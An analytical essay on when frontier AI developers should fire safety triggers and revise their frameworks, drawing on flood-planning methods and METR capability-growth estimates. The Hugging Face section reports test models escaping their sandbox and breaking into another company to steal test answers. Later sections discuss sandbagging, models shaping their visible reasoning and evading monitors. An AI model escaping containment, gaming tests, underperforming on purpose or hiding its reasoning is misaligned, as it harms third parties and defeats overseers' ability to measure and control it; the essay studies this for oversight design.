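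The last part, the default, is harder to follow than to write. Under the strict default in OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Less than two weeks later, some training and testing met them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

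The 2025 framework had left the Critical standard blank, so OpenAI wrote the standard and decided which work met it, within a few weeks and while a valuable model was waiting. The new controls may have been good, but a default of "halt until we have written the rules" ends as soon as the developer writes them.

### What each kind of trigger catches

**Calendar** triggers fire even when nothing seems to have happened, so they are good at catching slow drift and dangers that nobody thought to watch for. Their weakness is that planners set the interval to suit themselves, regardless of the pace of events. The interval can also be too short. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It had found that the schedule led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, and it extended the interval to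 six months.

**Capability** triggers fire when a model can do something new. Most conditions in frontier safety frameworks are of this kind, and most are stage triggers. In March 2025, however, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, so that every change of stage would also trigger a revision. The rule was sensible and took little extra work, but version 3.4 of the policy no longer includes it. Capability triggers miss changes that happen outside the model. Stelling and colleagues note that safeguards may need updating because attackers have found new methods or users have built better tools around a model, even if the model's own abilities haven't changed.

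An **incident** is the hardest evidence to explain away, and it can expose an assumption that nobody had written down. However, it comes only after something has gone wrong. Developers can get some earlier warning by counting near misses too, but only if someone recognises them.

**Forecast** triggers act on what people expect. Anthropic's research threshold applies if the company observes *or expects* a doubled rate of progress, and in November it applied because of the expectation. In a report dated the day before the filing, the company said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other where research is heading. Acting on a forecast gains time, but outsiders can hardly check an expectation the way they can check a measurement, and a company that would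 rather not reach a threshold can lower its forecast. Recording the forecast with a number and a date would at least let people check it against later results.

A **change in the outside world** may undermine a plan without changing any test result. Plan C depends on the leading company staying ahead, and no test of its own models would reveal that a rival had caught up. New laws are easy to date, but it is hard to tell when a rival gained an ability, because companies use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A trigger based on a rival's release may therefore fire months after the lead has gone.

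The most direct trigger is the **failure of a named assumption**, such as the smaller developer's claim about its researchers' productivity. It applies when something the plan depends on turns out to be false, wherever the evidence comes from. But it covers only the assumptions that somebody listed. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

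These weaknesses only partly overlap, so a sensible plan combines several kinds of trigger and reviews its assumptions as soon as any of them fires. If a developer can maintain only two, a named assumption and a calendar date work well together, because the named assumption is precise and the date gives people a regular occasion to look for assumptions they didn't list.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for deciding what to build when flood planners don't know how fast the water will rise, and applies it to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The method uses signposts much as RAND's Assumption-Based Planning does, but adds a map of what to do next when a measure stops working.

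Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which a measure no longer achieves its objective. For a dike that can cope with half a metre of sea level rise, the tipping point is half a metre. The dike lasts a century if the sea rises 5 mm a year, but only fifty years if it rises 10 mm a year. Planners can therefore be fairly sure of the tipping point while knowing very little about when it will be reached.

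The method has ten steps:

1. Describe the present situation, the objectives and the main uncertainties, so that people will be able to tell success from failure.
2. Run the present arrangements through a range of possible futures to find where they fall short.
3. List actions that could make up the shortfall.
4. Find each action's tipping point, and the earliest and latest dates at which it might arrive. Drop or redesign actions that do too little.
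5. Join the actions into pathways. For each tipping point, work out which other actions could still take over. The result looks like a metro map, with places to change lines before one of them ends.
6. Choose one or more preferred pathways. People who weigh cost and danger differently may prefer different ones.
7. Prepare contingency actions that keep the plan on its pathway or keep other pathways open. Choose signposts to watch, and for each one a trigger, the value at which an action begins.
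8. Write the plan, including what to do now and what to postpone.
9. Carry out the first actions.
10. Monitor the signposts, and return to earlier steps if the plan needs reassessing.

Most triggers in a staged AI safety plan are stage triggers, because they start a shift the plan already expects and leave the plan unchanged. A revision trigger is a finding that shows the plan needs to change. For example, if a flood plan assumes that a dike will fail only when water rises over the top, and engineers discover that it would fail through seepage long before then, they need a new plan.

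An AI developer could map the options for its biology safeguards and the points at which it would switch between them. It might start with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, which would reach its tipping point when outsiders find ways around it faster than the company can fix them. The company could then limit the model to vetted customers, and later end all outside use. If it published the model's weights, it could not switch to another option, because it could not take the weights back. The map would show which decisions close off others, and the company should postpone those for as long as possible.

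### London's flood plan

The best-known plan of this kind is the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2012), which covers tidal flooding in London and along the estuary until the end of the century. London's main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in operation since the early 1980s. The Agency compared options such as improving the existing system and building a new barrier further downstream, but left the choice for later. It set the date for that choice by working back from when a replacement might be necessary. Under the original plan, the government would choose around 2050 and have the new system working by about 2070.

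During research for the plan, climate scientists had already helped the planners reduce their worst-case rise in extreme water levels this century from 4.2 metres to 2.7 metres. This made the most expensive option, a permanent barrage across the river, much less likely to be necessary.

The Agency follows ten indicators. Some describe the hazard, such as average sea level, storm surge height and river flow. Others describe what floods could damage, including new building on the flood plain. There are also indicators for erosion, wildlife habitat, planning policy and public attitudes. The most instructive ones for AI are the physical condition of the defences and how often the Barrier closes. It closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, about as often as its engineers think wise in a year. Each closure succeeded, so a record of floods would have shown nothing wrong. A developer that counts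 only successful attacks on its models would miss similar warnings. It could also count the attacks that only its last safeguard stopped.

The Agency checks the indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan about every ten. The first check, in 2016, changed little. The ten-year review led to a revised plan in 2023, which moved the decision about the Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 and the raising of upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls upstream let the Barrier stay open on more high tides. These large changes came from a scheduled review, without a flood to prompt them.

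The comparison with AI fails in two ways, though. First, AI capability depends heavily on what developers decide, whereas sea level does not depend on what the Environment Agency decides about the Barrier. A pause slows AI progress, and news that a company is close to a threshold may make its competitors hurry. Second, AI test results are less trustworthy than tide gauge readings. Tide gauges are public and nobody gains by misreading them, but a developer runs most of the tests on its own models, has money at stake in the results, and may be testing a model that recognises the test.

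AI planners cannot borrow the Thames timetable, because AI risks can change much faster than sea level. If the sea rises 4 mm a year, it rises about 2 cm between the Agency's five-year checks. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it confirmed the level 25 days later. The Thames planners also knew roughly how to build every option on their map, while OpenAI had yet to specify the safeguards on its next line. AI planners can still define a tipping point by a condition, leave its date open, and monitor the strain on a safeguard as well as the danger.

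### When developers must review their frameworks

Current frameworks have many clauses that require more testing but few that require people to ask whether they are testing for the right thing.

Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, describing the dangers from its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. Each report must also list the threat models and explain how the company chose them. Between reports, the company must analyse any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and the 30-day rule covers internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim in its argument about misaligned models, so somebody could challenge that assumption directly. But the policy doesn't identify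 any finding that would oblige Anthropic to change its threat models. The responsible scaling officer proposes changes to the policy "as needed".

Anthropic nevertheless published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Readers' questions led to one of them, and further discussion of a threshold led to another. A company can therefore revise its policy without a trigger, but people outside the company cannot tell when a revision is overdue.

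OpenAI's framework is more promising because it lists threats that may later need thresholds. Besides its Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, it has Research Categories for dangers that are plausible but not yet well enough understood. The entry for models that could copy themselves and resist shutdown specifies the response in advance, which is to make this danger a Tracked Category. OpenAI reviews the list periodically, and its advisory group then considers whether the evidence justifies changing the framework. The entry would be a full revision trigger if it also specified what evidence would be enough.

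OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold. These conditions are defeaters, though the framework doesn't use that term. The framework's incident rules are weaker. OpenAI investigates the cause and works on a lasting solution, but it only "may" hold a retrospective to draw wider lessons.

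Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). That version committed the company to update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or the company's compliance with it, had become materially inadequate. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), staff and outside experts hold periodic threat-modelling exercises in which they start with a catastrophe and work out how an AI system could cause it. These exercises are the closest thing in any of these frameworks to a regular search for wrong assumptions, but Meta set no interval for them.

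The most complete clause comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and safeguards that have become less effective. Incidents involving another developer's similar models can count too.

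| Document | What makes people retest or reanalyse a model | What makes people rethink the threat model or framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 3 to 6 months since the last Risk Report; release of a significantly more capable model; 30 days after finding much greater risks in an internal model | No stated condition; changes "as needed" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Development and deployment of models that the framework covers | Periodic review, or significant new information |
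| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests against early-warning levels | One year, or grounds to think the framework inadequate |
| Meta, 2025 | Development and release of a frontier model | Periodic threat-modelling exercises, with no set interval |
| EU Code of Practice | Six months for a signatory's most capable models; evidence against the reasons for accepting a model's risks | Twelve months, or grounds such as a near miss or a change in development methods |

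A reader could often work out whether the developer is late in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column this is possible only for the yearly reviews. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks once a year, so a calendar trigger now applies to most of these companies whether or not they wrote one. The other triggers in the right-hand column all depend on the developer deciding that it has "reasonable grounds" or that information is "significant". A developer could fix this without new science by listing three or four findings that would automatically count.

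### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had turned off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to steal the answers to the test, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself on 21 July.

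The incident worked quickly as a trigger for emergency action. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. It later paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

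Revising the framework has taken longer. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but gave no date. Eleven weeks later it was still rating new models on the old scale, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows. OpenAI does not seem to have released a new version by early December.

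It is also hard to attribute the promise to the incident alone. The finding about Astra came 17 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the company cited both as reasons, along with rapid progress in its research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's position that the new measures were not solely a response to the breach. Perhaps either event would have been enough on its own, but we can't tell from the record.

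Other developers also had reason to review their own rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect eight days before Hugging Face's disclosure, and Google DeepMind's April update was earlier still, so neither can be a response. Neither company appears to have since published a revision because of the incident. They may have carried out internal reviews, which the EU code would not necessarily require them to publish.

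OpenAI's threat model had anticipated much of this. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might get past sandboxing and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But OpenAI was wrong about where safeguards were necessary. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. A new capability threshold would not have corrected that. The revision has to change which activities the safeguards cover, and OpenAI's August announcement suggests a change of that kind.

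There had been earlier signs. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents communicated in unexpected ways through an internal software service in May and compromised that service in early July. A trigger for near misses could have started a review then. For example, the rule could be that if agents under test open a channel the testers did not intend, the head of security must record it within two days. A separate team would then have two weeks to decide whether the test environment can still contain the models, and no test could run with the safeguards off until the team had decided.

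That rule would stop work too often. Agents do many odd things in tests, and staff who had to stop work every week would soon find reasons not to record them. The rule therefore needs a threshold, such as any contact between environments that the company had meant to keep apart. Even then, it would have missed some incidents. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions through a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

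## How early must a trigger fire?

A trigger has to fire before models become dangerous, because the developer needs time to respond. How early depends on how fast models are improving and how long the response takes. Planners have to estimate the speed of improvement, which has changed a lot in the past two years.

### The preparation-time rule

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months. Suppose also that the developer needs *p* months of preparation time, counted from the day a model first crosses the trigger level to the day the response is in place. In that time the capability doubles *p/d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(p/d). If the best model is at the trigger level *T* today, the best models will be at T × 2^(p/d) when the response is ready. This must not exceed the danger level *D*, so the highest safe setting for the trigger is:

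T = D / 2^(p/d)

The factor 2^(p/d) is the safety buffer, the margin between the level at which the trigger fires and the level thought dangerous.

Preparation time is easy to underestimate because it includes the delay before the next test. If a developer tests every three months, a model may cross the trigger level the day after a test and go unnoticed for three months. A single measurement then takes one to two weeks or more, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because evaluators have to restart failed runs and check whether the model cheated. If the developer allows two weeks for testing and two for its leaders to decide, a six-month preparation time leaves only two months to build the safeguard.

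The rule is easy to apply to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a six-month response needs a buffer of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, so the same response now needs a buffer of about 3.2.

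As an illustration, a developer might consider a model dangerous once it could do software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. The trigger should then be set at 92 hours under the older rate or 53 hours under the newer one. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November, so at the newer rate they would cross the 53-hour trigger in about three and a half months.

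### Which doubling rate to use

Estimates of the doubling time have varied with the period and the tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January 2026 with more long tasks. In June, *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), a report for Anthropic, put it at roughly four months.

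| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Buffer for a six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | From 2019 | 7 months | 1.8 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 2.6 |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 |
| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | Recent models | 4 months | 2.8 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 3.2 |

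Some of this variation comes from changes in how METR measures AI progress, not from the progress itself. Using its old tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the period from 2023, which would call for a buffer of 2.2. The buffer rose to 2.6 mainly because METR changed its tasks.

The 89-day figure may also be too fast to project forward. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range in 2024, which probably made growth look faster than it was. However, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November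 it was still about tenfold a year.

The rate should also be measured for the specific capability the trigger covers. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a biology threshold needs its own estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even in software, the length of tasks AI can complete on benchmarks has grown much faster than the length of tasks it can handle in real work at OpenAI and Google. If Naam is right, a trigger based on METR's rate will fire too early. That wastes money and goodwill, but it is much safer than firing too late.

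METR's time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different analyses, but that a systematic error in human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the November rate, that shift equals over four months of growth.

### How a fixed buffer fails

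Suppose the developer in the example set its trigger at 92 hours when the doubling time was seven months, and didn't change it when the doubling time fell to 3.6 months. Models then cross 92 hours, and the safeguard is ready six months later, as planned. By then the best models have a time horizon of about 290 hours, and they passed the danger level nearly three months earlier.

The stage trigger worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed a growth rate that no longer held. No missed deadline or abnormal test result exposed the error. The growth rate is therefore one of the plan's threat assumptions and needs its own revision trigger.

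The rule can set the level for this trigger. Rearranged, it gives the shortest doubling time a buffer can handle, p / log₂(buffer). For a developer with a six-month response and a fourfold buffer, that is three months. The developer could commit to recalculating every threshold within two weeks if the shortest doubling time in its estimated range falls below three months.

It matters that a developer sets its buffer using the fast end of an estimate's range. METR's January estimate was 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. A developer that used 131 days would have set a buffer of 2.6, which was too small for the rate reported ten months later. Using 107 days would have given a buffer of 3.3, which was just enough, though partly by luck.

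If progress becomes *s* times as fast, the developer has to raise the old buffer to the power *s*. At double speed, a buffer of 1.8 becomes 3.3, and a buffer of 6 becomes 36. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Over that range, a buffer of 1.8 would have to grow to between 2.2 and 5.9.

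Few planners would have allowed for this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Growth can also accelerate while the developer is still preparing. If the doubling time is 3.6 months when a model crosses the trigger level, and the growth rate rises steadily to twice its initial value over the next six months, the buffer has to be a factor of 5.7 instead of 3.2.

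### Anthropic's buffers

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. A three-month gap between tests leaves nearly seven months for everything else, and a six-month gap leaves nearly four. If progress becomes twice as fast, the buffer lasts five months. A six-month gap would then be longer than the buffer, unless the compute-based rule brought the test forward.

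In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It admitted that the round of tests had finished three days late and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict buffers confidently with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. It argued that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it might need quantitative predictions in future.

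The three-day delay hardly mattered, because with a seven-month doubling time it uses up about 1% of growth. The missing buffer was a much bigger problem, because a developer can't tell whether it has enough time to respond unless it knows how far a model is from the danger level. Yet the new policy only noted the difficulty with the buffer, while Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months in response to the late tests.

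The review partly supported the company's view that rushing makes tests worse. The extra days had let its teams get better performance out of the model, and some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The concern is fair, because a test that underestimates a model uses up the buffer just as a late test does.

The objection is that adding three months between tests allows up to three more months of unseen growth. In the worst case, a six-month preparation time becomes nine months, so the buffer has to rise from 1.8 to 2.4 at the seven-month doubling rate, or from 3.2 to 5.7 at the November rate. Anthropic did not pair the longer interval with a larger buffer in its review.

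Under this rule, slower tests are worthwhile at a seven-month doubling time only if they reveal at least 35% more ability than rushed ones would. At a 3.6-month doubling time, they have to reveal at least 78% more. So the decision was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now. A developer could avoid the choice by running quick tests every month and thorough ones every six months, and moving the thorough ones forward whenever a quick test gives a surprising result.

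### Responses that take years

Some safeguards take so long to build that no trigger can give enough warning. The usual example is protecting model weights from a major state's intelligence service. If this takes two years, the buffer has to be a factor of about 11 with a seven-month doubling time, and about 100 with a 3.6-month doubling time.

A hundredfold buffer below a danger level of 167 hours puts the trigger at about an hour and forty minutes. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already exceeded that on METR's revised figures. If a board had been required to approve a very expensive security programme that spring because a model could do two hours of programming, it would have had good reason to ask for better evidence. The trigger level is also far too sensitive to the growth rate. The buffer would be 64-fold with a doubling time of four months and 256-fold with one of three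 months.

The case for starting this kind of work must therefore rest on a forecast. *The Checklist* takes this view and places most of a developer's work in the preparation stage, even though much of that work is for the sake of later stages.

Developers can still use triggers for part of the response. Anthropic's security plans from 2024 included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, which a company can probably introduce fairly quickly, and buying hardware directly from vetted manufacturers, which is harder to do quickly. A developer can start the slow parts now and leave the quick ones until a trigger fires. At the November rate, every month of work it finishes in advance cuts the necessary buffer by about a sixth.

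A developer that started preparing too late can still delay the capability. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the company's share prospectus described the delay as a way to strengthen protection against the theft of its model weights. Anthropic says that no incident prompted the delay. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay helped the company move more staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which suggests that much of this work remained when the delay began.

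### A fixed wait

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that Congress require developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The rule does not depend on a buffer, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version, which exempts safety research. Amodei said the company may lengthen it.

A fixed wait is attractive because nobody has to estimate a doubling time or a danger level. Someone still has to decide which models the rule covers, but after that they only have to count days. The wait also guarantees a minimum time for testing. Rodriguez points out that when each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check each model before using it in that work. METR's standard measurement could take up most of Anthropic's 14 days. METR's investigation of AI research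 at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 60.

However, people and older models continue the research during the wait. If capability kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would still grow 1.8-fold in 90 days. The rule also doesn't limit how much better each new model can be, so the wait is the same for a small improvement and an enormous one unless the agency intervenes.

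The main drawback of waiting is that the developer loses some of its lead. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker concludes that a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any company's lead, but this overstates the loss, because a law would bind all the American companies and a company that waits does not lose the whole period. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor does. In a three-month wait, the developer does work that would have taken two months with the new model, so it loses one month. If the new model would triple the speed, the developer loses two months.

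But the loss recurs with every generation and grows as models become more useful. The law would not bind Chinese developers, so American companies would bear the full loss when competing with them. Amodei's answer is to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and protect models better against theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported in September.

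Other critics think the wait is too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI calls the proposed periods "too fast" and argues that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports Yoon, since a 90-day wait would still allow up to four generations of models a year, while Anthropic took five months in 2026 to get from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks powerful AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and because authoritarian states might build it first.

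People also disagree about whether regulators could manage the rule. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the plan would give officials great power without any checks. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably work out what dangers a particular model poses, so official approval could make dangerous development look respectable. Their objection applies less to the wait, which runs whatever the tests find, than to the decision at the end of it. If the results on day 90 are unclear, the agency has to decide with little evidence whether to extend the wait or let the model join the research.

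Anthropic's delay to its own pretraining is better designed in this respect. The company set a minimum of six weeks and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A law could likewise set a minimum wait and extend it until the developer has finished a list of safeguards agreed beforehand.

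## Why is capability growth hard to observe, and how late is a change noticed?

A capability test gives a range, sometimes a very wide one, but safety-buffer calculations rely on a developer's next test showing how capable its model is. Faster growth becomes visible only after several models have scored above the old trend. METR's analysis dates the faster improvement of Anthropic's models from October 2025, and METR published that finding thirteen months later.

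### Tests run out of hard tasks

A test stops being informative once a model passes nearly all of it, which evaluators call saturation, but capability becomes hard to measure before that point. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Fox warned in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the figure was probably noisy. Even at the growth rate METR reported in November, that interval covers more than a year of progress. A developer with a trigger at 20 hours could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

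Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to time. METR has to find skilled people and pay them for days of work. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, so passing one or two more could noticeably change a model's result. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which developers have their own reasons to train on. Some of the measured growth may therefore come from practice on the kinds of task in the test.

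METR keeps adding harder tasks, which helps. January's additions cut the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR did not retest models from before 2023 on the new suite, so it can't compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. A developer watching for a change in growth needs a fixed test, but a fixed test saturates as models improve.

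Companies' own tests have the same problem. Hjalmar Wijk, whom wunan quotes on LessWrong, noticed that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. A model that passes nearly every task may be slightly above the test's level or far above it. Wijk complained that Anthropic had very little evidence left for ruling out a dramatic acceleration of research.

### Tests favour tasks with clear answers

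A computer can mark thousands of attempts at a coding problem overnight, but a person has to read and judge a research proposal. Evaluators therefore use a lot of coding problems. Training also works best on tasks that a computer can mark, so models improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test.

METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In separate work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

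How much this matters depends on the threat model. An attacker who breaks into a computer knows at once that it worked, so benchmarks for hacking are probably fairly close to the real danger. Much of research, though, is deciding what to try next, so a plan that tracks AI research ability with coding tests may trigger too early. It could also trigger too late, since a sudden improvement in models' judgement might hardly show up in a coding score.

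### Models may hide what they can do

A model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For a staged plan, sandbagging is more dangerous than faked good behaviour because a low score lets the developer continue as planned.

Evaluators have mostly checked for sandbagging by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. When METR tested GPT-5, it used an AI system to review that reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR warned that extending this approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

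Since then, models' reasoning has become less useful as evidence. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Monitoring only their actions is not an adequate substitute. When the Institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier models had.

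The same low score is therefore weaker evidence in 2026 than it was in 2025. A developer could allow for this by recording, next to each result, whether the testers could read the model's reasoning and had reason to trust it. Losing readable, trustworthy reasoning ought to count as a revision trigger, because every claim that a model lacks an ability assumes that the model tried.

### The strongest models are out of sight

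Most measurements of frontier AI capability use models that the public can buy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that METR knew only by codenames. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Staff were using internal models like these to build the next ones while outsiders were testing the previous generation.

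Leaving out internal models affects the measured rate of growth as well as the level. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that observers and policymakers struggle to get a sense of how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

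### Staff cannot tell how much faster they are

People inside the companies can see the newest models, but they are poor judges of how the models affect their productivity. A METR experiment using data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable, mainly because many more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). AI probably helps those developers most, so the measured speed-up comes out too low.

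Surveys are easier to run, but the answers are hard to trust. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. It concluded that the results provided little information about the overall risk.

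Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines such numbers by taking them literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping its staff that much.

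Answers are inflated partly because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. Someone who runs five such experiments in a day may honestly report a huge gain, even though those experiments were the ones least worth doing. Bottlenecks also limit the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed how much more code Anthropic's researchers were producing and argued that research need not have sped up by the same amount. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the pace.

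### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these obstacles. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied the company's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

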